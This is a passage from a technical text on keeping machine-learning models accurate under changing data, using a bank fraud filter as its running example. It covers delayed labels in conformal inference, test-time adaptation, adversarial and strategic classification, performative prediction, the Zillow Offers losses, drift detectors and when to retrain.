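Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its level according to whether each set contained the truth, so label delay weakens it. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed a version in which the outcome of each prediction updates the level used $\tau$ steps later. A delay of 60 steps creates 60 interleaved sequences, each updated with only one outcome in 60. With the same target and step size, the limit on the gap between average and target coverage after 10,000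 predictions rises from 0.9 percentage points to 55, which is close to no guarantee.

Sharing one cut-off between all predictions works better in theory. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a limit for a method that adjusts a single cut-off $r$ whenever an outcome arrives. If the misfit scores lie between 0 and 1 and the longest delay is $d$ steps, the limit is

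$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \frac{d+1}{T},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step of 0.01 and a delay of 60, this is only 1.6 percentage points after 10,000 predictions, because the delay adds to the limit instead of multiplying it.

But the bank scores six million payments in 60 days, so $d$ is six million if the method updates after each payment. The limit would then take 600 million payments, or about 16 years, to fall to one percentage point. These are worst cases, and the real error may be much smaller. After a sudden change, a method that relies on disputes alone can't begin to correct the cut-off until they arrive. It may then overcorrect, because for the next 60 days it will keep receiving misses from sets made with the old cut-off.

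The effect of a delay also depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simplest simulations, a delay of 10 steps leaves 60% of the correlation between old and new errors if that time is about 20 steps, but almost none if it is 2 steps. The ratio predicted performance well in those simulations, but less well when large errors came in bursts or conditions switched between distinct states.

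Some outcomes stay unknown because nobody can follow up every case. Wang and Simeone's method chooses at random which pending cases to track and weights each observed outcome by one divided by its chance of being observed. If the bank follows up one payment in ten, each result counts ten times.

When a label arrives can also depend on whether the payment was fraudulent. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves, for a different monitoring method, that late labels do no harm if the delay is independent of the outcome. Disputes violate this condition, because a victim may report a fraud within days, while the bank can accept a payment as genuine only after 60 days without a dispute. The daily checks on randomly chosen payments avoid both the delay and this bias, but they find so few frauds that a cut-off for frauds would adapt very slowly.

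### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself during use, with no labels at all. A well-known method, Tent, adjusts a network's internal scaling on each new batch of inputs to make its predictions more confident. It does so by reducing their entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain.

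Test-time adaptation can help when a change affects every input alike and leaves the labels the same. Fog, for example, lowers the contrast of every picture, and rescaling the network's internal features can partly undo that. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes the "mild" setting in which researchers first tested such methods, where each batch has one type of shift and a shuffled mix of classes. In its three more realistic "wild" settings, the mix of classes changes over time, inputs arrive one at a time, or several types of shift occur together.

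The danger is that a model can reduce entropy to zero by giving the same answer to every input. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports results for several methods on photographs with 15 types of distortion. On brightened or darkened photographs, Tent's accuracy was 69.8%, close to that of newer methods. On foggy ones it was 1.5%, while another method, EATA, reached 45.6%. Across all 15 types, Tent averaged 24.1% and the best method 46.9%. These figures show how much the choice of method matters, but not how much is gained over leaving the model unchanged.

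To detect a collapse, *The Batch Size Can Be One* stores a representative of each class and regularly has the adapted model classify them all. If the model assigns a large share of them to one class, the method resets it. The check needs no new labels, but it detects only a collapse onto a few classes and would miss a model that had gradually learned to confuse two classes.

A fraud filter is a poor candidate for this kind of adaptation. If it collapsed into calling every payment genuine, its entropy would be zero and its accuracy 99%, so the usual figures would barely change. Even without a collapse, the method would lower a new fraud scheme's 2% score towards zero, much as pseudo-labels do. Fraudsters could also influence the filter just by making payments, because it adapts without labels. If the bank tries the method anyway, it should run the original filter alongside the adapted one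 and have staff check payments on which the two disagree.

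## When people respond to the predictions

A fraud filter changes the payments it will later classify, because thieves, customers and the bank all act on its predictions. Thieves who disguise a fraud to evade the filter change the input $x$ but not the true label $y$. People who want a favourable decision also change $x$. For example, someone might pay off a credit card before applying for a loan. This may change $y$ too, because a person with less debt may be more likely to repay. The decision can also change $y$ without anyone trying to influence the model. If the bank rates a borrower as risky and charges her more interest, the higher payments make her more likely to default.

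### Evasion as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that methods for concept drift let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. They modelled evasion as a game. The classifier's owner gains from right answers, loses from wrong ones and may have to pay to measure some features. The opponent pays $W(x,x')$ to change a malicious case from $x$ to $x'$, and does so only if

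$$W(x,x') < U_{\text{missed}} - U_{\text{caught}},$$

where $U$ is what each result is worth to the opponent.

Their classifier, naive Bayes, adds up each feature's contribution to the log odds that a case is malicious. The opponent's best response is the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, provided a success is worth more than the changes cost. Suppose a thief's payment is 3 points above the threshold. Changing the phone's language setting would take off 2 points and cost 1, using a more familiar merchant would take off 1.5 and cost 30, and using an older account would take off 3.5 and cost 50. If a successful fraud is worth 200, the thief will change the language and the merchant, at a total cost of 31, but if it is worth only 25, the thief will change nothing.

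The classifier can then respond by working backwards. For each case it receives, it adds up the probabilities of all the malicious cases the opponent would have turned into this one. Dalvi and colleagues tested both responses on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam one.

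| What spammers could do | Ordinary filter, original spam | Ordinary filter, altered spam | Filter that expects the alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 94 | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 94 | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once spammers could add 20 words. The filter designed for this performed as well as if no messages had been altered. It also blocked no legitimate messages in that test, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A spammer would have disguised any message that looked like obvious spam, so one that still looked that way was probably legitimate.

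These results are a best case for the defender. The new filter was built with exact knowledge of the spammers' costs and options, and the spammers were still responding to the old filter. In a longer version of the game, both sides kept adapting and never reached an equilibrium. Spammers added the words most typical of legitimate mail, the next filter learned to associate those words with spam, and spammers dropped them. The words then became typical of legitimate mail again, and spammers used them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

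### Training on altered cases

A more general defence is to train the filter on altered frauds. The developer uses the same lists of affordable alterations $\mathcal{A}(x_i)$ as in the test of recall under attack, but now minimises the loss on the worst version of each training case:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x_i)} \ell\big(f(x'), y_i\big).$$

For a genuine payment, the list contains only the payment itself.

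The protection usually reduces accuracy on unaltered cases. Suppose a suspicion score averages 0 for genuine payments and 3 for frauds, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and thieves can lower their scores by 1. If the two groups are the same size and both kinds of error are equally bad, ordinary training would flag payments that score above 1.5. Training on altered frauds would lower that cut-off to 1.

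| Cut-off | Genuine payments flagged | Original frauds caught | Altered frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

The lower cut-off raises accuracy from 81.2% to 84.1% if all thieves alter their payments, but lowers it from 93.3% to 90.9% if none do. It improves accuracy only if more than about 45% of thieves alter their payments. It also causes more false alarms for genuine customers, whether or not any thief adapts.

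If thieves find an unlisted change that lowers their scores by 2 instead of 1, the filter with the lower cut-off catches only half of their frauds. They may also change something else. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later treatment of the same game, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. A filter trained on frauds with reduced amounts may not recognise an unusual number of payments.

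Protecting a filter against one change can expose it more to another. A filter trained to ignore the language setting has to rely more on other features, such as whether the merchant is familiar, so thieves who can fake that feature may do better than before. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test for this problem, because they gave the filter the right list of alterations every time. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) found surprisingly few methods for resisting evasion when features are binary, as many are in malware detection.

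### Applicants who learn the cut-off

Opponents want the model to be wrong, but most people who respond to a model just want to be accepted. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled their behaviour as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). The Contestant sees it and moves from $x$ to the features that maximise

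$$f(x') - c(x,x'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Acceptance raises the first term by 2, so the Contestant moves if there is an accepted $x'$ that costs less than 2 to reach. The Jury wants its decisions to match the right answers for people's original features.

Suppose a college wants applicants able enough to score at least 60 on an entrance test, and sets the cut-off at 60. With little effort, applicants can add up to 5 points by learning test tricks that teach them nothing else. Anyone who would have scored 55 or more can now get in. If the college raises the cut-off to 65, an applicant who would have scored 60 can still reach it, but one who would have scored 59 can get only 64. The college then admits the same people it would have admitted with a cut-off of 60 if nobody had learned the tricks.

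This repair works only if everyone can pay for the extra points. Suppose half of the applicants can't afford the coaching, and each half has ten people at every whole score from 50 to 69. With a cut-off of 60, the college admits 50 coached applicants whose ability is below the standard. With a cut-off of 65, it makes no mistakes about the coached half but rejects 50 qualified people in the other half. At 63, it admits 20 unqualified applicants and rejects 30 qualified ones. The college makes 50 mistakes at every whole-number cut-off from 60 to 65, so its choice affects only who is harmed.

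Even when everyone can pay for coaching, the higher cut-off means that some qualified applicants now need coaching they could once do without. An applicant who scores 60, for example, now needs 5 more points to get in. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a measure of this from earlier work, called social burden, which is the minimum effort a qualified person needs to be accepted. At a cut-off of 65, qualified applicants who originally scored from 60 to 64 need 3 extra points on average.

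Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted cut-off comes close to the best possible result for a broad class of costs, which they call separable:

$$c(x,x') = \max\{0,\ c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}.$$

Sometimes the cost of changing one's features depends only on how much more the new set costs than the old one. For example, if a school favours children from homes with many books, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. In such cases the school should base its cut-off on the cost and raise it by the amount people are willing to pay. For general cost functions, even getting close to the best result is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore considers a weaker goal, a classifier that is only locally optimal.

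The cost in this model depends only on a person's features before and after the change. Two applicants with the same features therefore face the same cost for the same change, so the model can't represent the unequal access to coaching in the example unless the college also observes who can afford it.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function based on how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. They report that it beat an ordinary SVM when there was only a little gaming and their cost function was substantially wrong. This suggests that a defender does not need the exact costs that Dalvi and colleagues assumed, though the researchers modelled the spammers' responses rather than observing them.

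Keeping the cut-off secret is a common alternative, but Hardt and colleagues argue that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who must infer the rule, for example from the features of earlier applicants. Secrecy can also undermine the college's repair. A qualified applicant who scores 61 and believes the cut-off is still 60 will see no need for coaching, and the college will reject her.

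The analysis so far assumes that coaching changes the score but not the ability behind it. If a course teaches mathematics, and an applicant rises from 57 to 62 in both score and ability, raising the cut-off to 65 excludes someone the college wanted. The college would do better to encourage that kind of preparation. It could compare students' later grades to tell gaming from improvement. If students who went from 57 to 62 do as well as those who scored 62 without a course, the improvement was real. But the college will only have grades for students it admits, so it might have to admit a few at random from below the cut-off.

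### Predictions that change the outcome

Evasion and adjustment are both special cases of the framework in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a lender predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely and the prediction partly self-fulfilling. Other predictions are self-defeating. A forecast of a severe epidemic may lead a government to act early, making the epidemic milder than forecast.

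Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that it produces itself, which is the $R_{Q(f)}(f)$ of the evaluation step. Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces, and $z$ for an input with its label. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

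$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model on the data its predictions produce returns the same model, but a different model might do better on the data its own predictions would produce. An optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is measured on the data it would produce. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says that neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) adds that a stable model's risk is never lower than an optimal model's.

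Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. To add numbers to their example, suppose that 70% of risky borrowers would default if the bank predicted 50%, and that each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true rate by a quarter of a point. For safe borrowers, the true rate is 30% if the bank predicts 50%, and each point subtracted from the prediction lowers the true rate by a quarter of a point.

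If the bank starts by predicting 50% for everyone, 70% of the risky group default. After retraining, it predicts 70%, and the higher interest raises the true rate to 75%. It then predicts 75%, and the true rate rises to 76.25%. The predictions settle at 76.7%, where they match the outcomes, and the average squared error is 0.179. A bank that predicted 90% instead would have a lower error, 0.170, although only 80% of the risky group would default. Its predictions would be worse calibrated, but they would push both groups towards more predictable outcomes.

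The optimal model is therefore not necessarily one that anyone should want. Performative risk counts only prediction errors, so a bank can lower it by driving borrowers into the defaults it predicts. A lender that cares about repayment has to include repayment in the loss function.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining converges to a stable model. Three quantities matter. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The strong-convexity constant $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature, which determines how firmly the data fix the best parameters. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the loss's slope changes as the data or parameters change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

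$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its starting value or less. When the loss also changes only gradually with the data, every stable model lies close to every optimal one.

If outcomes respond too strongly to predictions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. A traffic app could have a similar problem if all drivers avoided a road it predicted would be congested, then all returned once it predicted the road would be clear.

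*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that a developer must decide after each new example whether to deploy an updated model or collect more data first. Deploying too often can cause so much shift that the model never settles, but a developer who never deploys gets no data about how people would respond.

These conditions are hard for a fraud filter to meet. Thieves may all abandon a trick as soon as the filter catches it, so a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data. The theory also requires the same model to produce the same distribution every time the bank deploys it. This fails if thieves remember what worked last year, or if the data drifts for other reasons. The loss must also be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses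 part of this by letting the distribution depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic because people respond to decisions, and different parameters can produce the same decisions.

Perdomo and colleagues' experiments used real credit records but simulated how applicants responded. The simulated applicants could change some features, such as the number of credit lines, but not others, such as age. A bank would have to estimate its own sensitivity, which requires seeing how the data changed under at least two different models. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the further problem that a decision can also determine which labels the bank sees.

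### Zillow's offers

The American property website Zillow ran a programme called Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to value homes, bought them directly from their owners and resold them. Fortune (2022) reported that Zillow charged sellers a fee of 5 to 9% and expected the programme to bring in up to $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032.

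In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. The home-buying business lost $422 million before tax that quarter, including the write-down, and Zillow expected to lose another $240 to $265 million in the next. Published totals differ by what they count. Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*, gives $569 million in write-downs, which is the $304 million plus the $265 million. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* gives a larger figure for the whole loss.

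Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". By his account, the market changed in a way the company's forecasts missed. *Priced to Sell* (2021) found that Zillow was asking a median of 6.2% less than it had paid for its 250 listed homes in Phoenix, although companies like it had been reselling homes there at a gain of about 10% only a few months earlier.

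The rival explanation is adverse selection, in which the sellers who accept an offer are mainly those the company has offered too much. Suppose a third of Zillow's valuations were $20,000 too low, a third were right and a third were $20,000 too high. Owners know what their homes are worth and will take up to $15,000 less for a quick sale. They refuse the low offers and accept the rest, so Zillow overpays by an average of $10,000, even though its valuations are right on average across all homes. Testing the algorithm on a random sample of homes would not reveal the problem.

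Lowering every offer by $10,000 would bring the average overpayment to zero. Lowering them by another $10,000 would not reduce it further, because owners who had been accepting $10,000 too little would now be offered $20,000 too little and refuse. Zillow would lose half its purchases.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) described this risk before Zillow's losses. Algorithms miss things that owners know, such as the view or a badly kept house next door. The paper found that companies like Zillow avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price from standard data, and earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. This is good evidence that adverse selection affects the business in general, but the data end in 2018, so they can't show how much of Zillow's 2021 loss came from it.

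Zillow's competitors faced the same market. *Zillow Exits iBuying* (2021) reports that Opendoor and Offerpad began paying less in July 2021, and Redfin's chief executive said his company had started lowering its offers in March (RealTrends, 2021). This suggests that the risk could have been managed, but it doesn't show whether Zillow's losses came from poor forecasting or adverse selection. Zillow told shareholders that more owners than expected had accepted its offers, but that doesn't settle the question either, because it would happen whether all the offers were too high or only some were. Amit Seru, one of Buchak's co-authors, told Kiger that Zillow had also bid more than its own model's valuations for some standard homes. If so, part of the loss came from a business decision and not from an error of the algorithm.

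The two explanations are also compatible, because adverse selection is more expensive when prices are less predictable. If the valuation errors in the example doubled to $40,000, owners would still refuse the low offers, and the average overpayment would double to $20,000. In their business-school case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022) call adverse selection one possible reason for the failure.

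Zillow's offers determined which homes it bought, so its purchases were a biased sample for judging the algorithm. The purchases may also have affected prices. Buchak and colleagues found that the arrival of companies like Zillow raised local prices, even in sales that did not involve them. An algorithm trained on recent sales would then have learned partly from prices that its own industry had helped raise.

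Zillow could separate the two explanations by looking at the offers that owners refused. If those homes later sold to other buyers for less than Zillow had offered, its valuations were too high in general. If they sold for more, while the homes Zillow bought sold for less than it had paid, the owners' choices account for at least part of the loss.

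## Noticing change and deciding when to retrain

Guo's list ends at step seven, when the model labels a new drink. A bank that runs a fraud filter also has to decide when to return to step one, because payments and fraudsters keep changing and most repairs begin with fresh data.

### Counting errors

Once labels arrive, the plainest sign of trouble is a rising error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, watches for one. After $i$ labelled cases it calculates the share of errors $p_i$ and its standard deviation,

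$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}},$$

and it stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives the two levels of the rule. The method issues a warning when $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and an alarm when $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), it starts building a new model at the warning level, while the old one goes on predicting.

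If a model has been wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases and its error rate then jumps to 20%, the warning comes after roughly 105 more cases and the alarm after roughly 240. If the model had handled 10,000 cases before the jump, the alarm would come after about 640, because the larger number of earlier cases dilutes the new errors.

Adaptive windows avoid this dilution. The best-known method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part. If their error rates differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and reports a change. It therefore compares an error rate of 10% directly with one of 20%, however long the model ran before the change. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* describes another method, EDDM, which tracks the distance between consecutive errors instead of the error rate.

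The overall error rate is a poor way to detect change in fraud detection. On the original day, the bank's filter made 1,190 errors, of which 990 were false alarms. On the day fraud halved, errors fell to 1,095, so DDM would have given no warning even though precision fell from 44.7% to 28.7%. The bank should track recall and the false positive rate separately, but recall depends on the number of missed frauds, which takes 60 days to count in full.

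Rare frauds also make the error rate noisy. In *When to Retrain*, ADWIN monitored a model on a dataset with 3.5% fraud. In 51 of 54 configurations, false alarms used up every permitted retraining before the drift began.

### Comparing inputs without labels

To avoid waiting for labels, the bank can compare this week's payments with those in the training data. A common two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

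$$D = \max_v \left|F_{\text{old}}(v) - F_{\text{new}}(v)\right|.$$

If 30% of old payments and 34% of new ones are below 20, $D$ is at least 0.04. With $n$ payments in each sample, $D$ is significant at the 0.1% level when it exceeds about $1.95\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 8.7 percentage points for samples of 1,000 but only 0.9 points for samples of 100,000. A bank with that many payments a day will get alarms about changes too small to matter.

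Testing many features also causes false alarms. If the bank tests 100 features a day at the 5% level, it should expect five alarms a day when nothing has changed. If it divides the level by the number of features, it should get a false alarm on at most about one day in twenty. This correction doesn't prevent alarms about real but trivial changes. In the fraud data from *When to Retrain*, 190 of 428 features shifted significantly at the 0.1% level between the first half and the second. Chance would account for less than one of them, yet the model did not get consistently worse.

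The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change rather than its statistical significance. It divides a feature into bins and compares the old share $o_j$ of cases in each bin with the new share $n_j$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_j (n_j - o_j)\ln\frac{n_j}{o_j}.$$

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) above 0.25 is a large shift. If phone payments rise from 10% to 30% of all payments, the PSI is 0.27, but the bank would still not know whether the filter handles phone payments badly.

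Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found a large shift that did more or less harm depending on how the hospital used the model. They trained XGBoost to predict at triage which patients would be admitted, using 2016 and 2017 visits to an Australian emergency department, and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The PSI for the patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter. The average AUC nevertheless rose slightly, from 0.860 in the original period to 0.875, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.012 to 0.047. A hospital that only ranked patients by their chance of admission would have noticed little, but if it added up the probabilities to forecast its need for beds, it would have been wrong by 7.4 beds a day, compared with almost none before.

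The bank can also test the filter's scores for changes, instead of testing its inputs. It then has only one distribution to watch, and the test ignores features that the filter doesn't use. But the test also misses any change that doesn't affect the scores, such as a new fraud scheme that looks like ordinary shopping.

### What the number of flags can reveal

The simplest output to monitor is the share of payments that the filter flags. The bank has already used it to estimate the base rate $\pi$ when reweighting training data. With $q$ for that share, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, the general formula is

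$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

If the filter flags 1,158 of 100,000 payments one day, the formula gives $(0.01158-0.01)/(0.80-0.01) = 0.002$, so fraud appears to have fallen from 1% to 0.2%. Random variation in one day's flags adds an error of about 0.04 percentage points. An error in the assumed false positive rate can change the estimate more. If that rate were actually 1.1% instead of 1%, the same count would imply a fraud rate of only 0.07%.

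The estimate is also wrong if recall has changed, as happened on the day of evasion described earlier. These three days look nearly the same to the bank.

| Base rate | Recall | Frauds caught | False alarms | Flags | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80% | 160 | 998 | 1,158 | 40 |
| 0.4% | 40% | 160 | 996 | 1,156 | 240 |
| 1.0% | 16.8% | 168 | 990 | 1,158 | 832 |

A cleverer statistic would not necessarily help. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of frauds as they used to look and $P_0$ the distribution of genuine payments. If fraud is at 0.4% and half of the fraudsters copy genuine payments perfectly, the bank receives

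$$0.004\left(\tfrac12 P_1 + \tfrac12 P_0\right) + 0.996\,P_0 = 0.002\,P_1 + 0.998\,P_0,$$

which is exactly what it would receive if fraud had fallen to 0.2% and nobody had changed tactics. No test on unlabelled payments can separate two identical distributions. The bank has to add an assumption, such as that frauds still look the same, and an opponent has every reason to make that assumption false.

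Random checks of payments that the filter let through can still separate evasion from a real fall in fraud, but they take longer than in the earlier example because fraud is rarer. Staff who check 200 payments a day for 16 days should find one or two frauds if fraud has fallen to 0.2%, and about eight if it is at 0.4% and half of the fraudsters are evading the filter. If they treat four or more frauds as evasion and fewer as a real fall, they would be wrong about 5% of the time in either case. Incoming disputes would also help, as long as victims of the new frauds complain as promptly as earlier victims did.

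Hospitals face the same problem when software clears X-rays that no radiologist will see. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software labels normal. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because users of medical devices rarely report it.

### How often models get worse

The best-known figure for how often models degrade comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), who reported degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four kinds of model with 32 datasets and simulated thousands of deployments at random dates. They trained each model on one year of data and compared its later error with its error at the start.

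The 91% figure is weak evidence of how often a typical model fails. Vela and colleagues don't state how large a rise in error counted as degradation. All the models predicted quantities rather than classes, and 26 of the 32 datasets were flight delays at different airports or share prices of different companies, so the results are far from independent. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

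Vela and colleagues also argue that "AI aging" is separate from drift, partly because some models failed on data with no abrupt changes, while others stayed accurate on the same data. But a fixed model's expected error can change with age only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. It seems more likely that the relation between inputs and outcomes changed in ways that a plot of the outcome did not show, and that some models depended more on the part that changed.

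In later studies, some models lost most of their accuracy and others stayed stable. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tested a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The classifier's AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. An AUC below 0.5 means that it ranked cases worse than chance, so some of its signals had probably reversed. *LAVA* (2024), which describes a system that predicts how long virtual machines will run, reports several months of stable accuracy in production, although keeping accuracy high required retraining about once a month. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts for 16 series of computer-load data and found sudden bursts of error in some series, but no general gradual decline.

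Fraud data gave worse results. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested anomaly detectors, which flag unusual payments, over four successive periods. Without retraining, one detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Fraud also became rarer between the second and third periods, falling from 3.49% to 3.13% of payments, which alone could have lowered F1 by at most about a tenth. Retrained detectors also declined, but their F1 was 6.4 to 9.5% higher than the unchanged detector's.

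Medical models also vary in how their performance changes over time. Every model in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* got worse, but their overall ranking did not change. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* concludes that neither decay nor stability is guaranteed.

Hospitals seem to rarely update their prediction models. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found reported updates for seven (13%). The true share may be higher, because a paper about a model's introduction often appears before anyone has had reason to update it.

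### Retraining by calendar or by alarm

Retraining on a fixed schedule needs no detector, but it ignores changes in the data. Retraining when an alarm goes off should avoid unnecessary retraining and respond sooner to a sudden change. *When to Retrain* compared the two approaches in 3,933 runs. Its main artificial test had 10,000 cases, with a change beginning halfway through, and allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings in total. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a fixed threshold, and the other used ADWIN. The table gives accuracy after the change began, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

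| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The calendar won clearly under sudden and gradual change. The error threshold's lead under recurring change was within the range of chance.

The alarms did worse mainly because they used their retraining allowance poorly. The threshold alarm was set at an error rate of 27%, close to the normal 23.8%, so noise often triggered it. When retraining was quick, this policy used its whole allowance before a sudden change and averaged 49.3% accuracy afterwards. When each retraining took 520 cases to complete, accuracy rose to 71.7%, because no new retraining could start while one was in progress. A compulsory wait between retrainings would probably have had the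 same effect, so the result is stronger evidence against alarms without such a wait than against alarms in general. Under gradual change, ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its allowance.

Slow approval can also disrupt a retraining schedule. When retraining was scheduled every 500 cases but took 520 cases to complete, every second retraining had to be skipped. A bank that plans to retrain a filter monthly but needs five weeks to train and approve it will get a new one only every two months, unless it works on two versions at once.

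In runs where the model also learned from every new label, the choice of policy made almost no practical difference. Each label arrived immediately after its prediction, so the result may not hold for a bank that waits 60 days for labels.

More frequent retraining does not always help. In the hospital study, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months raised it to 0.892. Both schedules trained on all earlier visits, so the newest visits had little weight.

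### Retraining by expected cost

A cost calculation gives a starting point for the calendar. Let $K$ be the cost of one retraining, including tests and approval, $b$ the recall lost per month in percentage points, and $V$ the monthly cost of losing one point. With a retraining every $T$ months, the average monthly cost of retraining and ageing is

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{bVT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{bV}}.$$

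The bank sees 30,000 frauds a month and loses 200 on each one it misses, so a percentage point of recall is worth 60,000 a month. For a filter that loses 2 points of recall a month and costs 60,000 to retrain, the best interval is one month. Halving or doubling that interval raises the total cost by only 25%. The label delay is not in the formula because it lowers recall by the same amount whatever the schedule.

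This assumes a steady decline. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, proposed a method called CARA that estimates the cost of keeping the old model as new data arrive. They give the example of a property firm whose customers mostly ask about mansions. If only the prices of studio flats have changed, retraining will do these customers little good. CARA therefore gives the old model's errors more weight when they resemble the cases it now has to predict:

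$$\psi(q) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathrm{sim}(q,x)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big),$$

where $q$ is a case to predict, $D$ is the newest labelled data and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. In its basic form, it adds up these costs, subtracts what the same calculation gives on the model's original training data, and retrains when the difference passes a threshold that worked well on past data.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast a model's future errors. They record how well each past model performed at each later date and fit a simple regression to the results. The regression also predicts how well a model trained next month would perform. They then compare the forecast total cost of retraining now with that of waiting, using a pessimistic estimate of each.

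On electricity price data, the new method retrained an average of 0.1 times when retraining was expensive and 2.5 times when it was cheap. ADWIN, at its stricter setting, averaged one retraining in both cases because it doesn't factor in cost. Across a range of retraining costs, the new method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on restaurant reviews.

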